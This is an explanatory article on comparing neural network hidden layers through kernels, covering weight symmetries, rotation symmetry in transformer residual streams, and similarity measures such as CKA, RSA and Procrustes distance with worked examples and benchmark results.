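# Comparing the hidden layers of neural networks through kernels

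## Why a hidden layer has no fixed coordinates

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Researchers often want to know whether two hidden layers represent the same inputs in the same way. The layers may be at different depths of one network, or in two networks that started training from different random weights. Neuroscientists ask the same question when they compare artificial networks with brain recordings. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, ask it because a finding about one network is more useful if it also holds for other networks.

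The neurons of a hidden layer have no fixed order, so two networks can compute the same function while neuron 5 in one corresponds to neuron 300 in the other. In some networks, one can also blend the neurons into new combinations without changing the output. Subtracting one layer's responses from the other's, neuron by neuron, therefore does not show how similar the layers are. A popular alternative is to compare their kernels. A kernel is a table that records how similar a layer's responses are for every pair of inputs, and reordering or rotating the neurons does not change it.

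Researchers disagree about whether the kernel is the right basis for comparison. Some want a measure that ignores every invertible linear change, including changes that stretch some directions and squeeze others. Others think single neurons carry meaning and want to match them one to one. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, but part of it is about which changes to a hidden layer leave the network's function unchanged, a question that can be answered fairly definitely with algebra.

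### Neurons, activations and kernels

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to the total, which gives the neuron's activation. Two common nonlinearities are ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A layer is a set of neurons that all take the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. A layer with weight matrix W and biases b turns an incoming vector z into σ(Wz + b), where σ is the nonlinearity, applied to each entry separately. Row 3 of W holds the incoming weights of neuron 3, and column 3 of the next layer's weight matrix holds its outgoing weights.

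To study a layer with N neurons, researchers run M inputs through the network and record each neuron's activation for each input. These activations form the representation matrix X, which has one row per input and one column per neuron. For example, with three inputs and two neurons, X might have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first input then activates only the first neuron, the second input activates only the second neuron, and the third input activates both.

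The kernel, or Gram matrix, is K = XXᵀ. Its entry for inputs i and j is the inner product of rows i and j of X, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. (To compare layers of different widths, one also divides by the width N, so that a wider layer does not get larger entries just because it has more terms.) In the example, the rows for the first two inputs have inner product 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, and the row for the third has inner product 1×1 + 1×1 = 2 with itself. The whole kernel has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2).

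The kernel also determines distances, because the squared distance between the responses to inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The responses to inputs 1 and 2 are a squared distance of 2 apart, and the response to input 3 is a squared distance of 1 from each. Each entry of K is a sum over the neurons, so K has no row or column for any individual neuron.

### Reorderings, sign flips and rescalings

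Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give an example of two different networks that compute the same function. Each has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, two outputs and no biases. In the first network, the hidden weight matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the output matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 1 and 2, and the outputs are 3 and 2. The second network swaps the rows of the hidden matrix, giving rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and the columns of the output matrix, giving rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). Its hidden activations for the same input are 2 and 1, but its outputs are still 0×2 + 3×1 = 3 and 1×2 + 0×1 = 2. The outputs match for every other input too, because the swap changes only the order of the neurons, and each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

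The argument extends easily to larger layers. Because σ acts on each entry separately, reordering the entries before or after applying it gives the same result: Pσ(Wz + b) = σ(PWz + Pb) for any permutation matrix P. Replacing the next layer's weight matrix V with VPᵀ then cancels the reordering, leaving the network's output unchanged. This is called permutation symmetry. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) uses it to merge separately trained networks. The paper counts 512! orderings, about 10^1166, for a layer of 512 neurons, and about 10^3498 for three such layers together. For comparison, its upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10^82. The ordering a network ends up with depends only on the random numbers used in its training run.

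In the three-input example, swapping the columns of X gives the rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The squared differences between this copy and X add up to 4. The squared entries of X also add up to 4, so by this measure the copy is as far from X as a layer with no activity would be. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) notes that, in general, the ordinary distance between a layer and a reordered copy is not zero except in very special cases, even though the two are intuitively identical. The copy's kernel is still K, because each entry is a sum and does not depend on the order of its terms.

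Some nonlinearities allow more than reordering. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. With N neurons, there are 2^N × N! equivalent settings. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces the permutation symmetry to Robert Hecht-Nielsen's work of 1990. It also describes Héctor Sussmann's 1992 result that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has superfluous neurons, reordering and sign flips turn one into the other.

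Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*, proved a similar theorem for tanh networks with many layers. They assume, among other things, that no bias is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, which holds for nearly all choices of weights. Sign flips don't change a kernel, since (−a)(−b) = ab. So every exact symmetry of the weights in these tanh networks leaves K unchanged.

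In a ReLU network, one can triple a neuron's incoming weights and bias and divide its outgoing weights by three without changing the network's function, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive number a. Doing this to the first neuron in the example changes X to (3, 0), (0, 1), (3, 1) and the kernel to (9, 0, 9), (0, 1, 1), (9, 1, 10). Input 3 used to be equally far from the other two inputs, but it is now three times as far from input 2 as from input 1. The kernel therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, which weakens the simplest argument for kernels, that they remove whatever is arbitrary about a hidden layer.

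A ReLU network can have symmetries, meaning changes to its parameters that leave its output the same, beyond reordering and positive rescaling. For example, a neuron with zero incoming weights outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but rescaling can't turn one bias into the other. Zhao and colleagues report that two-layer ReLU networks have no further symmetries except in a degenerate case where two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have others, and experiments suggest that these become more likely as depth increases and less likely as width increases.

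### What the next layer can undo

Reorderings, sign flips and positive rescalings are symmetries of the weights. Each changes the weights on both sides of a hidden layer but keeps the architecture and the function the same. Arguments about comparing layers often rely on a weaker condition, which is only that the next layer's weights could undo a linear map applied to the given activations.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that you can apply any invertible linear map to a layer's activations without changing the network's output, if you adjust the next layer's weights to undo it. The next layer depends on the activations X only through the product XVᵀ, where V contains that layer's weights. If XA replaces X and A⁻¹Vᵀ replaces Vᵀ, the product is XAA⁻¹Vᵀ = XVᵀ. The map A can rotate the activations, stretch them along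 some directions, shear them, or combine these.

Rotating the three responses in the example by 45 degrees gives, to two decimals, the rows (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). All six numbers change, but the kernel is still (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2), because inner products depend only on lengths and angles, which a rotation preserves. The next layer can undo the rotation by rotating its weights to match. However, a ReLU layer could not have produced these activations, because one of them is negative and ReLU never outputs a negative number. Producing them would require a different architecture, with an extra linear step after the ReLU.

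It also matters whether the rotation happens before or after the nonlinearity. If we rotate the same three responses by 180 degrees before the ReLU, every positive entry turns negative, the ReLU sets all six numbers to zero, and every later layer gives the same output for all three inputs. Godfrey and colleagues tested less destructive transformations on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed the weights of one layer ahead of its ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). The network recovered far more of its accuracy after a random permutation with positive rescaling than after a random orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection). The theory predicts this because almost surely no weights in the next layer can compensate for a random orthogonal transformation on all inputs.

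Godfrey and colleagues also work out, for several nonlinearities, which invertible maps applied before the nonlinearity can be matched by an invertible map after it. For the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, only permutations can. For ReLU, the maps are permutations combined with positive rescalings. A general rotation can be matched only when the nonlinearity is the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged.

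Preserving the function therefore does not single out rotations. The next layer could compensate for any invertible linear map, so if that is the test, a comparison based on kernels is too strict. Another test is whether the same architecture could produce the new activations with other weights. For a ReLU layer, only permutations and positive rescalings of the units pass this test. By that standard the kernel is too lenient, because it stays the same under every rotation, and also too strict, because it changes when units are rescaled. Replacing X by XA turns the kernel K = XXᵀ into XAAᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ for every X only if AAᵀ = I, meaning that A is orthogonal.

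Defending kernels requires the further premise that lengths and angles among the responses matter but the directions of the axes do not. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), a normalised similarity between two kernels, try to justify this premise from how training works. Theorists of wide networks derive it from the Gaussian random weights that training usually starts with.

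### Where rotation is an exact symmetry

In a deep linear network, which has layers but no nonlinearity, the two tests agree. The output of a two-layer linear network is W₂W₁z, and replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ leaves it unchanged for any invertible Q. Rotation is therefore an exact symmetry, but so is stretching. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that we can distinguish the two by considering, among all the weights that solve a task, only those with the smallest sum of squares. Rotating a layer's neurons preserves this sum, but stretching can increase it. For example, if a single hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 2, their product is 4 and their sum of squares is 8. Tripling the incoming weight and dividing the outgoing weight by three keeps the product at 4 but raises the sum of squares to above 36.

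In a two-layer linear network, the minimum-norm solutions differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so the training data determine the kernel completely. Braun and colleagues prove the same for solutions that minimise the size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights together. Without such a constraint, the kernel depends on which of many equally good solutions training reaches. The result for constrained solutions is probably the cleanest algebraic argument for kernels. However, it depends on a preference for small weights as well as on the function the network computes, and the proof covers only linear networks.

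Statisticians know the linear ambiguity from factor analysis, where they call it the rotation problem. In the notebook *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that if ordinary neural networks have anything like this problem, it is a mistake to read meaning into a single unit. Even if unit 37 represents a particular grandmother's face, there are equivalent networks in which no single unit does. A hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons does not have the rotation problem as an exact symmetry, so Shalizi's argument needs further evidence there. The argument is stronger for one part of the networks behind current language models.

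These networks are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment. Each block takes a normalised copy of this vector as input and adds its output to the vector. No pointwise nonlinearity acts on the residual stream directly. Many recent models normalise with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating.

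*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a theorem. With vectors written as rows, we multiply the embedding matrix, which supplies the starting vectors, by an orthogonal matrix Q on the right. In every block, we multiply the input matrices by Qᵀ on the left and the output matrices by Q on the right. We also multiply the final matrix, which produces the predictions, by Qᵀ on the left. The residual stream X then becomes XQ throughout, but each block's internal computation and the network's predictions stay the same.

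The method uses this freedom to shrink models. It rotates the activations between blocks so that most of their variation lies along a few coordinates, then deletes the coordinates along which they vary least. The rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99 per cent of their performance on a set of tasks.

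The theorem assumes RMSNorm in its bare form. In practice the layer also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates with different gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that if one leaves distinct gains in place, only permutations and sign flips of the coordinates survive. Coordinate 17 of one model may then be minus coordinate 203 of another, but it cannot be a blend of several. The full rotation comes back once one folds the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices. Folding is exact: Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write it as a single identity, in which the gains move from the normalisation into the matrix that follows. Whether the residual stream of a given model "has" rotation symmetry is thus partly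 a matter of how one chooses to store its weights. (Some designs rescale a block's output after its last matrix and before adding it to the stream. No following matrix is then available to absorb that gain, and the rotation fails.)

Older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out one direction, the vector of all ones, which a general rotation moves. Sweeney finds that the only signed permutations still permitted are plain permutations and those combined with one overall sign flip. In his numerical check, permitted relabellings of seven models changed their output scores by at most 0.00013, while flipping signs independently in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed them by about 106. Here too, the freedom to rotate can be restored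 by subtracting the average earlier, in the matrices that feed the stream, which leaves an RMSNorm transformer.

Inside the blocks, the allowed maps depend on the component. For the hidden neurons of an ordinary feed-forward block, Li and Shen list permutations. For the gated variety, which multiplies two sets of activations together, they also list a rescaling of each neuron. Attention heads, which move information between words, allow every invertible map of their value vectors, because these vectors pass through no nonlinearity before the head's output matrix.

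| Where one records the activations | Changes of weights that preserve the function | Does the kernel stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of a linear network | Every invertible linear map | Only under orthogonal transformations |
| tanh layer | Permutations, sign flips | Yes |
| ReLU layer | Permutations, positive rescalings | Not under rescalings |
| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains folded in | Orthogonal transformations, one overall scale | Yes, up to a constant factor |
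| Residual stream, RMSNorm, gains in place | Permutations, sign flips | Yes |
| Value vectors in an attention head | Every invertible linear map | Only under orthogonal transformations |

Kernels fit the transformer architecture best in the residual stream with its gains folded in, because rotations and reflections are exact symmetries there and an overall change of scale only multiplies K by a constant. These symmetries mean that a transformer with suitably rotated or reflected weights could compute the same function. Training may still leave a transformer with privileged axes, which are single coordinates that carry meaning a random direction does not.

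## The case for comparing kernels

Neuroscientists can compare a recording from a monkey's brain, a scan of a person's brain and an artificial network, even though the three have no neurons in common. They show the same pictures to the monkey, the person and the network, work out which pictures produce similar responses within each, and compare the results. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced this method, called representational similarity analysis (RSA), in 2008. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces its roots to psychology in 1970 and philosophy in 1986.

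Kornblith and colleagues applied the same strategy to deep learning with CKA. They argue that a measure of similarity should ignore rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but not stretching. Kernels suit this aim because of a theorem about what they preserve.

### What a kernel preserves

Let X and Y hold the responses of two equally wide layers to the same M inputs. Then XXᵀ = YYᵀ exactly when Y = XQ for some orthogonal matrix Q.

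We already know that if Y = XQ, the kernels are equal because QQᵀ = I. For the other direction, suppose the kernels are equal, and write xᵢ and yᵢ for the rows of X and Y. For any numbers c₁, …, c_M, the squared length of the mixture Σcᵢxᵢ is the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j. The same sum gives the squared length of Σcᵢyᵢ, so the two mixtures have equal length. If Σcᵢxᵢ is zero, then Σcᵢyᵢ must be zero too. We can therefore define, without contradiction, a linear map that sends each xᵢ to yᵢ and each mixture Σcᵢxᵢ to Σcᵢyᵢ.

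This map preserves lengths, and therefore angles. It takes the space spanned by the rows of X onto the space spanned by the rows of Y, so the two spaces have the same dimension. Since the layers are equally wide, the orthogonal complements of these spaces also have the same dimension. Any length-preserving linear map between the complements completes the orthogonal matrix Q.

If the widths differ, we add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, which changes no inner product. Dividing each kernel by its layer's width N is the same as first dividing the activations by √N, so the theorem applies to the rescaled activations. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) uses the same fact to connect several of the measures below.

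We can illustrate the theorem by rebuilding the three-input example from its kernel, which has the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The response to input 1 has length 1, so we can draw it as an arrow of length 1 in any direction. The response to input 2 also has length 1 and is at right angles to the first, which leaves two choices that are mirror images of each other. The response to input 3 has inner product 1 with both, so it must be their sum, and the kernel therefore determines all three responses up to a rotation and a reflection.

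The kernel therefore discards only rotations and reflections of a layer's responses, and we can compute from K any property that stays the same under every orthogonal transformation. Two layers with the same kernel differ only by such a transformation, so they must share these properties.

Comparing kernels also doesn't require pairing neurons, because a kernel's rows and columns stand for inputs, which the two layers share. Kernels therefore still work when no good pairing exists, for example because one network spreads over five neurons what another has in two. The computational advantage is smaller. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! orderings, but Williams and colleagues point out that finding the best one-to-one pairing is a standard assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons.

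### Why ignore rotation but not stretching?

The theorem describes what a kernel discards but doesn't justify discarding it. Kornblith and colleagues argue for discarding it partly because rotation preserves the distances between inputs, which seem to matter. They trained two image classifiers with the same architecture from different random weights, then plotted the test images along the two directions in which each network's activations varied most. The two plots looked alike. Distances depend mainly on such high-variance directions, so they too are similar across networks. Methods that transfer the style of one picture to another also rely on distances between activations.

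The kernel also matters during training. Suppose the next layer has one linear output with weights w, so that its predictions for the M inputs are Xw. Let r be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to these predictions. The gradient for w is Xᵀr, so a gradient step of size η changes w by −ηXᵀr and the predictions by −ηXXᵀr = −ηKr. As long as the activations stay fixed, they affect learning only through the kernel and the starting predictions.

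If we replace X by XQ, with Q orthogonal, the kernel stays the same. The starting predictions also have the same distribution, because independent Gaussian weights are equally likely to point in any direction. If we replace X by XA for a general invertible A, each step changes the predictions by −ηXAAᵀXᵀr, and learning proceeds differently unless A is orthogonal. Kornblith and colleagues state that, for whole networks whose starting weights have a rotation-symmetric distribution, applying a fixed orthogonal transformation to the activations leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged, but applying an arbitrary linear map does not.

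Stretching can change what a network learns first. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of outputs over the inputs that K only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss, the error shrinks fastest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In the three-input example, the non-zero eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so the network learns the pattern (1, 1, 2) three times as fast as the pattern (1, −1, 0), which separates input 1 from input 2. Tripling the first neuron changes the eigenvalues to about 18.5 and 1.5. The fastest pattern is then roughly (0.94, 0.06, 1), which separates inputs 1 and 3 from input 2.

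This partly answers the objection that a ReLU layer's kernel depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. That choice does not affect what the network computes now, but it would probably change further training. But this answer defends the kernel as a description of how the next layer would learn, and many people who compare trained networks want to know what the networks compute now. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, can train differently when the coordinates are rotated.

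A measure that is unaffected by both rotations and the rescaling of individual neurons must be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues reject such measures partly because they cannot distinguish between any two layers with linearly independent responses once there are at least as many neurons as inputs.

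### From kernels to CKA

To turn two kernels into one score, Kornblith and colleagues first centre the activations by subtracting each neuron's average over the M inputs. Adding the same vector to every response doesn't change the distances between responses, and the next layer's bias can undo it. Centring multiplies X on the left by C = I − 11ᵀ/M, where 1 is a column of ones. The kernel becomes CKC, in which every row and column sums to zero.

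In the example, both neurons have an average activation of 2/3. The centred responses are (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3). The centred kernel, multiplied by 9 to clear the fractions, has the rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). If we triple the first neuron's activations, the same scaled kernel has the rows (13, −20, 7), (−20, 37, −17) and (7, −17, 10).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernels, treating each table as one long list of numbers. We multiply matching entries, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

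CKA = tr(K_X K_Y) / √(tr(K_X²) · tr(K_Y²))

Here K_X and K_Y are the centred kernels, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example, the products add up to 450, and the squared entries of the two tables add up to 90 and 3,114. The score is 450/√(90 × 3,114), or about 0.85. Swapping the two neurons, rotating them, or tripling both would have given exactly 1.

The numerator has a second form. If X and Y are centred, tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY), because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other does not change the trace. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. Each entry of XᵀY is M − 1 times the covariance between one neuron in X and one neuron in Y. So comparing the similarities between all pairs of inputs is the same, up to a constant factor, as adding up the squared covariances between all pairs of neurons. In the example, the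 four entries of XᵀY are 2, −1/3, −1 and 2/3, and their squares add up to 50/9. The matching sums within each layer are 10/9 and 346/9, which again gives 50/√3460.

This identity saves computation when there are many more inputs than neurons. For 50,000 images and 500 neurons, it replaces a 50,000 by 50,000 table with a 500 by 500 one. The identity also explains why CKA has its lowest value, 0, when no neuron in one layer covaries with any neuron in the other, and its highest value, 1, when the centred kernels are proportional. By the theorem, the kernels are proportional exactly when a rotation or reflection, a change of overall scale and a shift turn one layer's responses into the other's.

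Between these extremes, CKA mostly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by comparing it with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the responses correlate as strongly as possible. Both scores sum the squared overlaps between the two layers' principal components, the directions ordered by how much variance they carry. CCA weights all the overlaps equally, while CKA weights each one by the product of the two components' variances.

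For example, suppose each of two layers has one direction with variance 10 and another with variance 1. If the layers match exactly on the large direction and are otherwise uncorrelated, CKA is 100/101, or about 0.99. If they match only on the small direction, CKA is about 0.01. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

Kornblith and colleagues think high-variance directions deserve more weight because separately trained networks share them. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, the kernels acted similarly mainly on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. In the last hidden layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, one per class. But with this weighting, a difference confined to low-variance directions hardly changes the score, even if later layers depend on those directions.

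CKA also works with other kernels. The Gaussian, or RBF, kernel replaces the inner product with a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between two responses grows. It depends only on distances, so rotation doesn't change it either. Its bandwidth sets how quickly the number falls. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows.

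### RSA is nearly the same measure

RSA has many versions. *ReSi* (2024) explains that each version needs one function to compare pairs of responses within each system, which produces a table per system, and another to compare the two tables. Many researchers fill the tables with squared distances, while CKA uses inner products. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that this choice hardly matters and that the main difference between the methods is centring.

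The squared distance between responses i and j is Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along row i, and Kⱼⱼ is constant down column j, so centring the table removes both and leaves CDC = −2CKC. The factor of −2 appears for both systems and cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared distances, centring and a cosine therefore gives exactly the same number as linear CKA.

Most RSA studies do not centre their tables in this way, which can greatly change the result. Suppose one neuron responds to three inputs with 1, −1 and 0, and a neuron in another network responds to the same inputs with 1, 1 and −2. These responses are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between responses are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. The cosine similarity between these two sets of distances is 1/3, which Williams shows is the lowest possible value for three points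 in a plane. Their Pearson correlation, a common choice in RSA, is −1. Williams leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

Another common version of RSA is not fully invariant to rotation. It measures the dissimilarity of two responses as one minus their correlation across neurons. The correlation subtracts each response's average over the neurons, which singles out the all-ones direction, as LayerNorm does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists RSA in its default form as invariant to permutations but not to orthogonal transformations.

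On real data, the versions often agree better than the three-point example suggests. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares different people's brain responses to the same photographs. Across brain regions, CKA scores correlated at 0.91 with scores from RSA using Pearson correlation. CKA scores were relatively higher for a region on the side of the visual cortex and lower for early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant directions. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a result by Jörn Diedrichsen and colleagues that linear CKA is equivalent, under certain conditions, to RSA on whitened distance tables. Whitening corrects for correlations between the tables' entries.

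### Distances between kernels

CKA measures the angle between two centred kernels. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) measure the straight-line distance between them, which they call CKD. They divide each kernel by the layer's width, subtract one centred kernel from the other, and take the square root of the average squared entry. The CKD between the example and its tripled copy is 8/9. Williams's result also applies to CKD, so CKD is proportional to the distance between two centred tables of squared distances.

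Unlike CKA, CKD depends on overall scale, so doubling every activation in one layer changes it. Xiong and colleagues chose to study CKD mainly because its square has an unbiased estimator, while CKA has none. They also credit Harvey and colleagues with showing that CKD equals the average distance, over random tasks, between signals decoded from the two layers.

The Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two layers' centred responses after one set is rotated or reflected to bring it as close as possible to the other. For layers of equal width, this is the smallest value of ‖CX − CYQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The best choice is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of (CY)ᵀCX, which splits it into two orthogonal matrices and a diagonal one. In the example, the distance between the centred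 responses and their tripled copy is 1.63 before alignment and 1.58 after it.

Although the Procrustes distance compares aligned activations, Harvey and colleagues prove that it equals the Bures distance, which uses only the two centred kernels. The Bures distance comes from quantum information theory, and its square is

tr(K_X) + tr(K_Y) − 2 tr((K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½).

Expanding the square of the Procrustes distance shows why they are equal. The first two terms are the sums of squared activations, which are also the traces of the kernels. The last term is minus twice the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, where X and Y are now centred. The squares of these singular values are the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX, or XᵀK_YX. Apart from zeros, these are also the eigenvalues of K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½, because XXᵀ = K_X. So the last terms agree as well, and the kernels alone give the same distance as fitting the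 best rotation.

Dividing the last term (without its factor of −2) by √(tr(K_X) · tr(K_Y)) gives the normalised Bures similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 as CKA does. For the tripled example, the normalised Bures similarity is 0.92 and CKA is 0.85. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three, and proved that they constrain each other only loosely when kernels have many dimensions. They differ because CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of XᵀY, while the Bures similarity adds up the singular values themselves, which gives weaker directions more weight. A CKA of 0.8 and a Bures similarity of 0.8 therefore do not necessarily mean the same degree of resemblance.

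### Which of these are true metrics?

A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between things one regards as equivalent, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The inequality matters when researchers sort many networks into clusters, because it guarantees that if networks A and C are both close to B, they cannot be far apart.

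One minus CKA breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose the centred kernel of B is at 45 degrees to those of A and C, which are at right angles to each other. CKA is the cosine of the angle, so one minus CKA is 0.29 from A to B and from B to C, but 1 from A to C. The angles themselves are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the inequality. Williams and colleagues show that the arccosine of CKA is always a metric.

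They also looked for violations in data. For recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, standard RSA with rank correlation produced a violation for 14 of 1,128 pairs of regions. One minus the normalised Bures similarity produced one for 17 of the same 1,128 pairs, and for 10,128 of 100,000 pairs in a large collection of image classifiers. Taking the arccosine of the similarity, instead of subtracting it from one, removes these violations. It can also change the conclusions, as the two versions grouped the mouse brain regions into noticeably different family trees.

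| Measure | What it compares | Ignores overall scale? | True metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Angle between centred kernels | Yes | No, but its arccosine is |
| RSA with centred squared distances and a cosine | The same number as linear CKA | Yes | No, but its arccosine is |
| RSA with rank correlation | Order of the dissimilarities | Yes | No |
| CKD | Distance between centred kernels | No | Yes |
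| Procrustes distance, equal to Bures distance | Responses after the best rotation or reflection | No | Yes |
| Normalised Bures similarity | Angle between responses after the best rotation or reflection | Yes | No, but its arccosine is |

### Can a measure find the matching layer?

These properties do not settle which measure is most useful, so Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test. If we train the same architecture twice from different random weights, layer 4 of one network should resemble layer 4 of the other more than it resembles the other's layer 3 or layer 7. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each layer of each network, they picked the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would be right about one time in nine.

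"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compares CKA with several versions of CCA. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. The comparison also includes linear regression, which measures how well weighted sums of one layer's neurons predict the other's, and HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion), which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant factor.

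They then repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. Each had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward blocks, so a random guess would be right one time in twelve. They recorded activations at four points in each sublayer: after normalisation, after multiplication by the learned gains, after the attention or feed-forward step, and after adding the result back to the residual stream. The table gives the percentage of layers or sublayers that each measure matched correctly.

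| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer: normalised | After gains | After attention or feed-forward | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
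| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |

(The bandwidths are fractions of the median distance between responses.)

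On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost always right, while most versions of CCA did no better than guessing. This is strong evidence that separately trained networks have something in common that CCA misses. It is weaker evidence for kernels themselves, because HSIC uses the same kernels as CKA and ignores the same rotations, yet was right only 22.2 per cent of the time. Dividing by the size of the kernels therefore made a large difference. The test also left out the Procrustes distance and one-to-one matching of neurons, so it doesn't show whether they would have done as well.

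On the transformers, CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points, and it beat even the best Gaussian version of CKA after the attention or feed-forward step. The 99.3 per cent that made CKA popular came from one kind of network, so it doesn't show that linear CKA is the better tool for language models.

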